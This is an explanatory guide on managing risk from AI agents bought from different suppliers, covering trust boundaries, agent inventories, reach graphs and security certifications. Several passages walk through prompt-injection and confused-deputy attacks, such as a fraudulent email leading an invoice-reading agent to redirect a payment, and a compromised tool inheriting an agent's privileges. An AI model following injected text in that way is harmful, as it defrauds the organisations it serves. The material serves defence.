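# AI agents from different suppliers: setting trust boundaries and managing supply-chain risk

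## What changes when agents come from different suppliers

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent with suitable tools can follow a single instruction to read an invoice, look up the order, notice that the amounts differ and write to the seller. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as the defining feature because it lets the system notice when one approach fails and try another. They wrote the report for the Australian government at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, and it covers agents that meet across organisational boundaries.

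Many organisations buy agents instead of building them. Large software firms embed agents in products that staff already use, cloud platforms sell services for running them, and start-ups sell agents for a single job such as customer service. A supplier is an organisation that builds or runs all or part of an agent that another organisation uses. The deploying organisation puts the agent into use and is responsible for what it does. Some suppliers secure their products better than others, and agents are allowed to read and do different things, so a weakness in one supplier's agent can expose systems that the deploying organisation meant only another agent to access.

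### The parts of an agent and who supplies them

The model does the planning, but it only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send an email or change a record on its own. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop the "harness". It turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back as text, and can pause at set points for a person's approval. Further software, the "scaffold", connects the model to particular tools, such as a mail system or a payments ledger, and often to a memory, which keeps information from one task to the next. Memory matters for security because a misleading message stored today can still affect what the agent does next month.

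Each part of an agent can come from a different firm. A company that sells an agent may have rented the model from a large provider, written the software around it and taken some of the tools from independent developers. The model provider is then a fourth party to the buyer, meaning a supplier's supplier, and the buyer may have no contract with it.

Two protocols make this kind of mixing easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. An MCP server can offer tools (functions to call), resources (data to read) and prompts (ready-made templates), which the application containing the model discovers and uses on the user's behalf. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent security, argues that MCP turns the choice of tools into a supply-chain problem, because independent and possibly untrustworthy developers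 write and distribute them. Public registries already list tens of thousands of MCP servers. The second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents from different suppliers find and message each other. Compatibility with either protocol is not evidence that a system is well secured.

### An invented manufacturer with four agents

The rest of the discussion uses one fictional example of a manufacturer and its agents.

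| Agent | Who supplies it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | The manufacturer's own staff built it, on a model from an outside provider | Approves payments up to $10,000 |
| Bank-details agent | A large business-software vendor embedded it in a product the manufacturer already uses | Edits the bank details of suppliers |
| Invoice reader | A start-up sells it as a service | Reads a shared mailbox and extracts invoices |
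| Sales agent | A parts supplier runs it for its own benefit | Sends quotes to the manufacturer |

The purchasing agent works from the invoices that the reader extracts, and the money goes to whatever account is in the supplier record. Nobody at the manufacturer planned to connect the agents. Different departments brought them in one at a time, and they interact through the mailbox and the supplier records.

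A handful of terms describe what can go wrong here, and each has a fixed meaning.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust boundary | A point where data, instructions or authority pass between parties that should not assume each other sound | An outsider's email crosses one when the invoice reader opens it |
| Supplier maturity | How reliably a supplier prevents, finds, reports and repairs security faults, going by evidence | The start-up can show that it told its customers about a past fault within a day |
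| Access right | Permission for an agent to read, change or trigger something | The purchasing agent may approve a payment of $9,000 |
| Reach | Everything an agent can affect, directly through its access rights or indirectly through other agents | The invoice reader cannot pay anyone, yet payments depend on what it extracts |
| Delegated authority | A limited permission to act that one person or agent passes to another | The finance manager lets the purchasing agent approve small payments on her behalf |
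| Handoff | The passing of a task or result from one agent to another | The invoice reader sends the purchasing agent a name, an amount and a due date |
| Prompt injection | Text in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction | A sentence in an emailed invoice leads the reader to report a false change of bank |
| Confused deputy | A trusted agent that someone leads into using its own access rights for a party that lacks them | A stranger with no access to the supplier records gets the bank-details agent to change one |
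| Provenance | Verifiable evidence of who built a component, from what source and by what process | A signed record shows which firm built the reader's latest version, and from which code |

One email can involve most of these. Suppose a fraudster posing as a real parts maker writes to the shared mailbox, and text in the message leads the invoice reader to report that the maker has changed banks. The bank-details agent receives this report from another of the company's own agents, accepts it and edits the record. A week later the purchasing agent approves a genuine invoice for $8,000, and the money goes to the fraudster. An auditor who compared each agent's actions with its access rights would find no breach, because the invoice reader read a mailbox, the bank-details agent edited bank details and the purchasing agent approved a payment below its limit.

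### Why an ordinary vendor review falls short

Companies have reviewed software vendors for decades. Before anyone installs a product, a reviewer finds out what it does, checks how the vendor builds and protects it, perhaps tests it, and approves or rejects it. Chen and colleagues argue that agents break all four assumptions that make this kind of security work tractable: engineers can define acceptable behaviour in advance, tests before release can catch unsafe behaviour, compromises are exceptional, and authority passes between known parties in a stable way.

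Acceptable behaviour is harder to define for an agent than for ordinary software. An ordinary invoice scanner follows its code, whereas an agent's behaviour is determined as it runs by the model's output, the documents it retrieves, the results its tools return, the contents of its memory and a user request that may be vague. Reid and colleagues explain that risk assessors need a full list of the activities they are approving, which nobody can write for a broad agent. Many projects never leave the experimental stage because the assessors will not approve them. The usual solution is to narrow what the agent can do until it fits a conventional assessment, but this gives up some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive. Reid and colleagues suggest two possible alternatives: approving an agent's plans one by one, or letting it build up a record over time as an apprentice does. They add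 that the comparison with an apprentice is limited, since nobody can discipline an AI system or hold it answerable.

Testing also cannot rule out unsafe behaviour in combinations of inputs and tools that the testers never tried. A vendor's test results are therefore only partial evidence that its agent is safe, but testing is still worthwhile because it can expose many faults before they do damage.

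The text an agent reads can also redirect it. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. Before the flaw was patched, a specially written email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. This is awkward for someone reviewing vendors, because an outsider who can send email can exploit such a flaw even when the vendor is honest and competent and the customer has configured the product as the manual recommends.

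Injection attempts are easy to find. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, who documented 506 in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Because the figure counts only attempts, a buyer can learn very little from it about how often they succeed against a well-defended business product.

In a firm with several agents, one may ask another to do something, and the second has to decide whether someone with the right authority is behind the request. According to Reid and colleagues, models are generally poor at this because their training does not teach them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad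 access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every action took place under a trusted identity. The attack requires no unusual failure, and a review of the minor tool alone would probably have rated it harmless.

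An agent's authority can also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000, realises during a negotiation lasting several days that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in its access system. The agent checked its limit only once, on the first day, and closes the deal for more than $10,000. Reid and colleagues attribute the unauthorised deal to an error in how the access system was implemented. Because the seller is another company, the buyer's practical recourse is the dispute process of the marketplace where the two agents met.

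A vendor review examines one supplier and one product. It would miss the manufacturer's $8,000 loss, which comes from the way three agents connect, one built in-house and two bought from separate vendors. A tampered component or a stolen credential could start the same chain of events. The review is still useful. ASD's ACSC and its partners insist that agents are IT systems and that established security practice still applies to them, and Reid and colleagues say much the same about supplier checks, narrow permissions and the separation of duties. But the review needs additions, and there is better evidence that these failures can happen than about what prevents them. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues collected, 37 were preprints, and they found the literature fairly mature in describing attacks but weak on deployment controls and on withdrawing an agent's permissions.

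### Who governs the agents

How much a deploying organisation can do about this depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets the objectives and permissions of every agent in the system, and it can change or stop any agent without anyone else's agreement.

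Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept a common set of rules. The participants may negotiate the rules, or one party, such as a marketplace operator, may impose them. The rules usually have a contractual part, covering obligations and liability, and a technical part, covering message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Each organisation still controls its own agents, but it cannot inspect or stop anyone else's. If something goes wrong between its agents and another organisation's, it cannot reverse the damage alone and has to go through the other organisation, a dispute process or the courts.

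In open environments, no one governs the whole system. An agent may meet others whose owners, purposes and security are unknown, and early good behaviour proves little because an adversary can fake it. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any counterparty in these environments may be hostile. An organisation in an open environment also faces all the problems of the first two tiers.

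Reid and colleagues hold that a company stays in the first tier when it buys an agent from outside. Where a vendor runs an agent for a customer, they treat the two as jointly deploying one agent, which stays under the customer's governance. A counterparty agent is governed by another organisation, and one's own agent only exchanges messages with it. A practical test is who can give the agent its objectives and who can switch it off. The manufacturer can disable the start-up's invoice reader and cut off its mailbox. It can do neither to the parts supplier's sales agent, which works for the parts supplier and presumably aims to get it a good price. The manufacturer can only decline to deal with that agent or limit what its messages can trigger.

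So three of the four agents belong in the first tier. The sales agent puts the manufacturer in the second tier if the two companies have agreed rules that cover their agents, and in the third if they haven't. A company can enter either of these tiers without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers gains an independently governed agent as soon as someone on the other side starts using one.

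The first tier may overstate how well the manufacturer knows its agents, though. Reid and colleagues base trust in that tier on direct knowledge of each agent, which fits the purchasing agent that the manufacturer's own staff built better than it fits the other two. The manufacturer has authority over how it uses the invoice reader, but most of what it knows about the reader's code, model and updates comes from the start-up. Buyers of agents are normally in this position, so they need evidence of a supplier's maturity.

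### How common connected agents are

Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. Organisations had several agents but were not building systems in which agents from different business functions worked together through explicit protocols. The main exception was software development, where a coding agent may start helper agents to work on parts of a task. Even dealings between companies tended to have a person at one end. Walmart, for example, used agents from Pactum to negotiate with human representatives of its suppliers.

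This finding comes from consultations with selected firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and agent start-ups, for which the report thanks ten people. It gives a reasonable picture of what some informed practitioners were seeing, but it isn't a basis for estimating percentages. The finding also concerns agents that are deliberately coordinated. Reid and colleagues note that agents working for different people in one organisation may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, which is roughly how the manufacturer's agents meet. A company may therefore have a multi-agent system without having planned one.

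### The advice of six national cyber agencies

The United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced the release of the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners on 1 May 2026. The US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom also wrote it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), described it as the agencies' first joint guidance on securing agents.

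ASD's ACSC and its partners group the risks under five headings: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (the connections among agents, tools and the outside world) and accountability (the difficulty of tracing what caused an action). Their recommendations run from system design to daily operation, with separate notes for developers, vendors and operators.

The agencies' most restrictive advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. They give this advice because security practices, evaluation methods and standards for agents are immature. Until that changes, they want organisations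 to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Read literally, this would rule out most of what the manufacturer is doing. Approving payments and editing bank details are hardly low-risk tasks, and a mailbox full of other companies' invoices contains sensitive information. But the guidance also explains how to require human approval before high-impact actions, and it opens by noting that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence. It is general, non-binding advice, and the agencies seem to expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work than it recommends.

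The manufacturer could follow the advice more closely and still keep its agents. The bank-details agent could propose changes, and a member of staff could confirm each one with the supplier by telephone, which would have stopped the $8,000 fraud whatever the email contained. Every change would then take staff time. If the manufacturer decides the calls aren't worth the time, it is relying on the bank-details agent, the invoice reader that feeds it and the two companies that sell them.

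## Listing the agents and tracing what each can reach

The manufacturer can decide how far to trust an agent only if it knows the agent exists. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. Its report, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), found that 82% of respondents said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents. The title overstates the finding, because agents that have been discovered are no longer unknown. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

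Most of the other figures also come from companies with something to sell. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, retells a case that the security firm CrowdStrike presented at a product launch. An unnamed Fortune 500 customer had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 active on its computers. CrowdStrike chose this single customer for a keynote, and the 18,000 could represent far fewer products if every installation of the same coding assistant was counted separately. IBM, which sells AI governance software, reports in *What is AI Agent Sprawl?* that 18% of organisations have a current and complete inventory of their agents.

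There seems to be no independent figure for how many unknown agents an inventory typically finds, though it is reasonable to expect some. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed its industries' use of AI in late 2025, but it published observations without percentages. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in 2024. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a partial understanding of it, and outside suppliers provided a third of the uses. That survey is now old and covered AI in general.

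### Where to look

Agents enter an organisation by several routes, and each route leaves its own evidence.

| How the agent arrives | Where the evidence lies | What that evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys it | Contracts, invoices, card statements, expense claims | Free plans and trials, and features inside older products |
| An update adds it to existing software | Release notes, administrator settings, the supplier's answers | Features that the supplier did not announce clearly |
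| Staff connect it themselves | Lists of approved connections, sign-in logs, network traffic, files on laptops | Pasted passwords, personal accounts, short-lived scripts |
| A customer or partner starts using it | Portal accounts, software connections, incoming messages, the partner's answers | Agents that write from a person's ordinary address |

Purchase records are the easiest place to start. The manufacturer would find the start-up's invoice reader listed as a subscription, and its own purchasing agent as a monthly bill from the model provider. It would not find the bank-details agent, because it bought the software before that agent was included.

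The usual review misses embedded agents for the same reason. In a webcast covered by SC Media, host Joshua Marpet and Demi Ben-Ari of Panorays, which sells supplier-risk software, discussed suppliers that pass an annual security assessment and then add AI months later through a routine update. To the customer, this looks like a new feature of a product that has already passed. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026), an article that promotes the security company Reco, gives the example of Slack Code, which Salesforce launched in August 2026. It lets users bring a coding agent into a chat, where the agent can write code and propose changes to a company's software. The inventory therefore needs a line for each product that could contain an agent, with a named person who reads the release notes and checks the settings.

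Sign-in logs alone are unlikely to reveal every agent. The Hacker News reports that, in the environments Reco studied, only about 282 of about 1,280 outside products containing AI used single sign-on, which lets staff log in to many products with one account. A product containing AI isn't necessarily an agent, so these figures don't count hidden agents, but they suggest that a search of the central sign-in log would miss most of the places where one could be. Agents that do sign in may be hard to recognise. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 43% said their organisations gave agents shared or generic accounts and 31% said theirs let agents work under a person's identity.

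Staff also connect agents on their own. When an employee allows an outside application to read her email, the email system normally records the grant, and an administrator can list all such grants with their permissions. The list won't show whether an application uses a language model, so someone has to check the unfamiliar names. Asking staff is worthwhile but unreliable. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI.

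Canale and Soulis also compare the technical evidence. A web gateway matches traffic against a catalogue of known services, so it misses services outside the catalogue, models that run on the laptop and, usually, laptops away from the office network. It also cannot identify the program that opened a connection. A list of installed software covers commercial products but not a home-made agent, which may be a script of a few dozen lines. Configuration files are a useful supplement because they often name the MCP servers an agent can use, even when the agent isn't running.

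They built a Windows detector that combines these traces and tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. For comparison, they tested two rules based only on behaviour, such as whether a program held an internet connection and ran commands. Both rules flagged every "behavioural twin", a program that acts just like an agent but contacts a service without AI. The detector also checked which service the program was contacting. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs, though it caught an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test is too small to show how well the detector would work across a whole company. No scan of the manufacturer's laptops would find the invoice reader, which runs on the start-up's servers.

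Counterparty agents are the hardest to list because nobody at the manufacturer buys, installs or approves them. The manufacturer can ask its trading partners and check the accounts on its supplier portal, but if a partner's agent writes ordinary emails from a salesperson's address, the manufacturer may never know. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports that even internally, 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell the two apart. Listing the channel is more practical than trying to find each agent. The entry for the shared mailbox could state that any sender may be an agent.

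### Comparing the lists and keeping them current

None of these sources is complete, so it helps to compare them. If an application appears among the approved connections but not in the purchase records, it is probably free, on trial or part of another product. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, checking it periodically against the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it. Denying access also helps to complete the list, because when an unlisted agent stops working, whoever depends on it has to come forward. This won't catch an agent that uses an employee's account.

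Software can do part of the comparison. Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents* (2026) describes a product that scans several agent platforms and lists their agents in one inventory. Dataiku's case for the product is that most platforms can detect only the agents built on them. Express Computer's *Salesforce moves to rein in ‘agent sprawl’ with expanded MuleSoft Agent Fabric* describes scanners that also record which actions an agent can take, which model it uses and which data it may access. Both articles repeat the vendors' own claims. These scanners cover only the platforms that the customer can connect to them, so they miss the parts supplier's sales agent.

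An inventory also goes out of date, and agents may speed this up by creating scripts and connections of their own. Canale and Soulis model this using the share of unapproved tools that a company retires each month (δ), the share of those tools that are agents (φ), and the number of new tools that each of these agents creates in a month (σ). The total grows exponentially when σφ > δ. If a tenth of the tools are agents and each creates one new tool a month, the company has to retire at least 10% of its unapproved tools every month to prevent exponential growth. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they note that the model leaves out real limits such as employees' attention. The model is therefore a reason to repeat the search, but it can't be used to forecast how many tools there will be.

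### What to write down

The Australian Government's *AI register template* (2026) is a reasonable starting point. It covers AI features inside common software and has fields for the owner, source, purpose, data and known limitations. It has no separate fields for access rights, the model provider or the other agents a system messages, which all matter when agents are connected. Information Age's *The AI inventory is the EU AI Act artefact most teams underestimate* recommends recording how people use a system's output, which comes closer to tracing what the system can reach.

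For the manufacturer's invoice reader, a fuller record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The accounts payable manager |
| Supplier | The start-up, with a contact for security incidents |
| Model provider | Named by the start-up in March; not confirmed independently |
| Access rights | Read the shared mailbox |
| Data held | Copies of invoices on the start-up's servers |
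| Whose text it reads | Anyone who can email the mailbox |
| Agents it messages | The purchasing agent and the bank-details agent |
| Date of last change | The start-up's latest update, in September |

The owner should be a person rather than a department, so that there is someone to contact when something goes wrong. In the survey of 228 professionals, 15% were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unwanted. Each agent also needs its own record, even when one supplier provides several. Ben-Ari points out that AI in one of a software company's products can create risks that its other products don't have, and the same applies to agents. The date of last change shows whether an agent has changed since it was last assessed and so needs reassessing.

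### Finding the supplier's suppliers

The model provider is often the hardest field to fill in. IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* quotes the regulator's finding that when AI is embedded in a larger product, the foundation models and fourth parties behind it are "opaque" to the buyer. APRA still expects firms to map their full AI supply chain, including fourth parties, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026). Firms have to rely on supplier disclosures for much of that map.

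The manufacturer should ask the start-up which models the invoice reader uses, who hosts them, and which outside tools or agents can see the invoices or change the output. It can compare the answer with the start-up's privacy notice, release notes and list of subprocessors (companies that handle personal data on its behalf). The subprocessor list may leave out a developer whose code is in the product but who never receives any data.

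The technical evidence available depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on the manufacturer's computers, network traffic and configuration settings can show which service it contacts. Canale and Soulis warn that the service may be an aggregator, which resells many companies' models through one connection, so the model behind it stays hidden. If the supplier hosts the agent, as the start-up does, the manufacturer sees only its own traffic with the supplier, so the record should say that the provider is unconfirmed.

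Fourth parties have their own suppliers, so the chain can be long. It is reasonable to stop tracing at a company that can neither see sensitive data nor affect what the agent does. Searching the finished records for repeated names can reveal shared suppliers. If the purchasing agent and the invoice reader use the same model provider, a fault there could affect both, even though the manufacturer bought them separately. APRA saw some firms relying heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI.

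### Reach as a graph

The access rights in a record show what an agent can do directly. According to The Hacker News, an agent's own configuration screen rarely shows what it can reach through other products, data stores and agents. The manufacturer therefore has to combine the records, and a directed graph is a convenient way to do it. Each point is an agent or a system, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A may be able to change what B contains or does.

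Three kinds of link produce arrows:

- A credential link runs from an agent to a system that its access rights let it change. The bank-details agent has one to the supplier records.
- A message link runs from a sender to an agent that acts on what it receives. The invoice reader has one to the purchasing agent.
- A shared-store link runs from a store, such as a mailbox or database, to whatever reads it. If one agent writes to the store and another reads it, the first can influence the second without ever sending it a message.

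The arrows show influence, which runs opposite to trust. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that if agent A fully trusts agent B, a compromise of B can affect A. The arrow therefore goes from B to A. When an agent can read a store, the arrow goes from the store to the agent. Read access still belongs in the record because a hijacked agent could leak whatever it reads. If the store contains passwords, the agent also gains a credential link to every system they open.

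To find an agent's reach:

1. Write the agent's name on a list.
2. Follow every arrow that leaves it, and add whatever is at the other end.
3. Do the same for each new name, noting the kind of link and what can pass along it.
4. Stop when a full pass adds no new names.

The procedure always ends, even if the arrows form a loop, because each name goes on the list only once. The start-up's invoice reader can only read a mailbox, so it has no outgoing credential links. Its trace looks like this.

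| Pass | Arrow | Kind of link | What can pass along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice reader → purchasing agent | Message | A supplier's name, an amount and a due date |
| 1 | Invoice reader → bank-details agent | Message | A report that a supplier has changed banks |
| 2 | Purchasing agent → payment system | Credential | Approval of a payment of up to $10,000 |
| 2 | Bank-details agent → supplier records | Credential | A new account number |
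| 3 | Supplier records → payment system | Shared store | The account that receives the money |

The third pass leads back to the payment system, which is already on the list, so the trace ends there. With read access to one mailbox, the reader can influence two agents, as well as the supplier records and the payment system. A false invoice could cause a payment, and a false report to the embedded bank-details agent could redirect a genuine one, as in the $8,000 fraud. The path through the bank-details agent is more serious because the $10,000 limit applies only to payments the purchasing agent approves. A $200,000 payment that staff approve by hand would also go to the wrong account if the payment system takes the account number from the same records.

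Following the arrows backwards from something valuable shows everyone who can influence it. Ben-Ari recommends identifying the most valuable data and most critical processes before deciding which suppliers need the closest scrutiny, and a company with hundreds of agents could start its tracing there. Starting from the payment system, the manufacturer would trace back to the purchasing agent and the supplier records, then the bank-details agent, the invoice reader, the shared mailbox and finally anyone who can email that mailbox. That includes the parts supplier's sales agent if it sends its quotes there, even though it has no access rights at the manufacturer.

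In a large company the graph may connect almost everything, which is why the last column of the table matters. An arrow that carries only an amount and a date gives an attacker much less room than one that carries free text. The graph also doesn't show how likely an attack is to get through each link. Those probabilities are added as part of calculating the combined risk. People need to be on the graph too. If a manager approves payments after reading only an agent's summary, the agent has a message link to her, and her approval may not stop a false invoice.

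## Judging a supplier's security maturity

A fault in the invoice reader could redirect a payment, so the manufacturer needs to know how well the start-up prevents faults and how it handles the ones it misses. Buyers often confuse judging the supplier with judging whether the particular agent is sound or whether they can run it safely.

A supplier with mature security practices can still release a risky agent, such as one that follows instructions hidden in an email. A simple agent can have little power to do harm even if its supplier is careless. Even a sound agent from a careful supplier is dangerous if the customer gives it an administrator's account and nobody reads its logs. ASD's ACSC and its partners list what an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job is done, and an incident plan that staff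 have rehearsed.

HubSpot and its business customers share responsibility for Breeze Agents. A business builds its agents by filling in HubSpot's templates. By default, a person must approve an agent's actions, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

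The manufacturer can judge its own readiness by asking, for example, whether someone could switch off the invoice reader on a Sunday and whether staff could process invoices by hand for a week. It can also learn a good deal about the agent from its own tests, but it has to rely mostly on outside evidence to judge the supplier's security practice.

### The evidence a buyer can get

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

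| Evidence | What it covers | Who examines it | How often | What stays unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | The supplier's account of its own controls | The supplier, sometimes with an automated check | When a buyer asks or a registry requires it | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's general security controls | An auditor that the supplier hires | Usually every year | How the agent behaves |
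| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI | A certification body | Every three years, with annual checks | How the agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its safeguards | The scheme's owner and an auditor | Annual audit, quarterly tests | Anything outside the scope the supplier chose |
| Published safety documentation | Whatever the supplier decides to publish | Usually the supplier | Often only at a major release | Results the supplier leaves out |
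| Outside test report | One version, against set claims or attacks | A testing firm | Usually once per version | Later versions and the customer's own set-up |
| Record of handling faults | What the supplier did when something went wrong | Customers, researchers and the supplier | After each fault | Faults that nobody disclosed |

The order is only a guide. A supplier's own report with full test results can be more useful than a certificate with a vague scope.

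### Questionnaires and general certificates

The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR, where suppliers post evidence about their security. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 1 of the AI part of the programme, in which a supplier completes a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, about how its service implements the alliance's list of AI controls. No outside auditor checks the answers. A supplier can earn an extra badge by submitting them to Valid-AI-ted, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) describes as an automated quality check that uses a language model. This may catch vague or missing answers, but a tool that checks only the supplier's own answers has no obvious way to detect false ones that are stated confidently.

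A questionnaire is more useful when its questions are specific to agents. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine suggests asking what the agent can do in the customer's systems, whose permissions its connectors use, whether it keeps a full audit trail and how the vendor prevents misuse. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence it can check. The start-up can easily answer yes when asked whether it keeps logs, so the manufacturer can request the complete log of one test invoice to see what the start-up actually records.

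SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 both involve an outside auditor. SOC 2 is a report on a service company's controls under the rules of the AICPA, the American accountants' body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, so Type 2 is the one to ask for. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both can help the manufacturer check everyday controls, such as whether the start-up removes the accounts of staff who leave. Such controls matter because a thief with an employee's password could read the manufacturer's invoices without interacting with the model.

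Neither certificate shows whether a malicious email can redirect the invoice reader. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions fall outside the scope of SOC 2. He adds that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The manufacturer should read the report itself, including its scope and any exceptions the auditor found, rather than rely on a logo on the start-up's website.

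### Certificates for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, including its policies and how it assesses risks. The current edition dates from 2023, according to Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then check whether it works in practice. The company must also state its role, such as AI provider, producer or user. A certificate that covers a supplier only as a user of AI, for instance in its own office, would give little information about the product it sells. A newer standard covers the certification bodies, including their competence and conflicts of interest, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

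Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme adds the alliance's own controls to an ordinary audit. When it launched in November 2025, a supplier needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to the alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Suppliers can now also qualify through ISO/IEC 27001, both ISO standards together, or SOC 2. The alliance's overview of STAR pairs each route with a questionnaire that has passed an automated check. Two suppliers with Level 2 listings may therefore have gone through quite different audits. The list of controls also changed when version 1.1 appeared in July 2026, so the buyer should ask which version the auditor used.

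AIUC-1 comes closest to examining the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. ElevenLabs, a certified supplier, says the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of prompts before issuing a certificate. AIUC then repeats its technical tests every quarter.

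Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses on the agents they insure. This gives AIUC some reason to be strict, but only for agents whose suppliers buy the insurance and for losses the policy covers.

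Other relationships reduce the certificate's independence. A Cloud Security Alliance page on the assessment process explains that AIUC helps the supplier close gaps before testing it. This probably improves the product, but it makes AIUC both adviser and examiner. UiPath, an automation company, helped develop the standard and then earned a certificate under it. The alliance was also involved in developing the standard, according to the audit firm Schellman (2026). *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the alliance's registry began displaying the AIUC-1 mark in July 2026. The mark there is based on the same assessment, so it doesn't give buyers a second opinion.

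A more practical problem is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit for certification. The start-up could certify its invoice reader with one model and later run it on another for the manufacturer. Zeltser still considers the report useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows it covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

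### What suppliers publish about their agents

The AI Agent Index is the most systematic account of what suppliers disclose. The latest edition covers 30 agents, which Staufer and colleagues chose from 95 candidates they found using language models with search tools. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle vague instructions. It also had to meet at least one of three tests of significance: high public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry bodies or had signed certain safety commitments. It had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills.

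The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, including details of the company, technical design, autonomy, interaction with other systems and safety. They relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the agents. At least one other author reviewed every entry, and the developers had four weeks to send corrections, though only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. "None found" means the researchers found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed the feature was absent.

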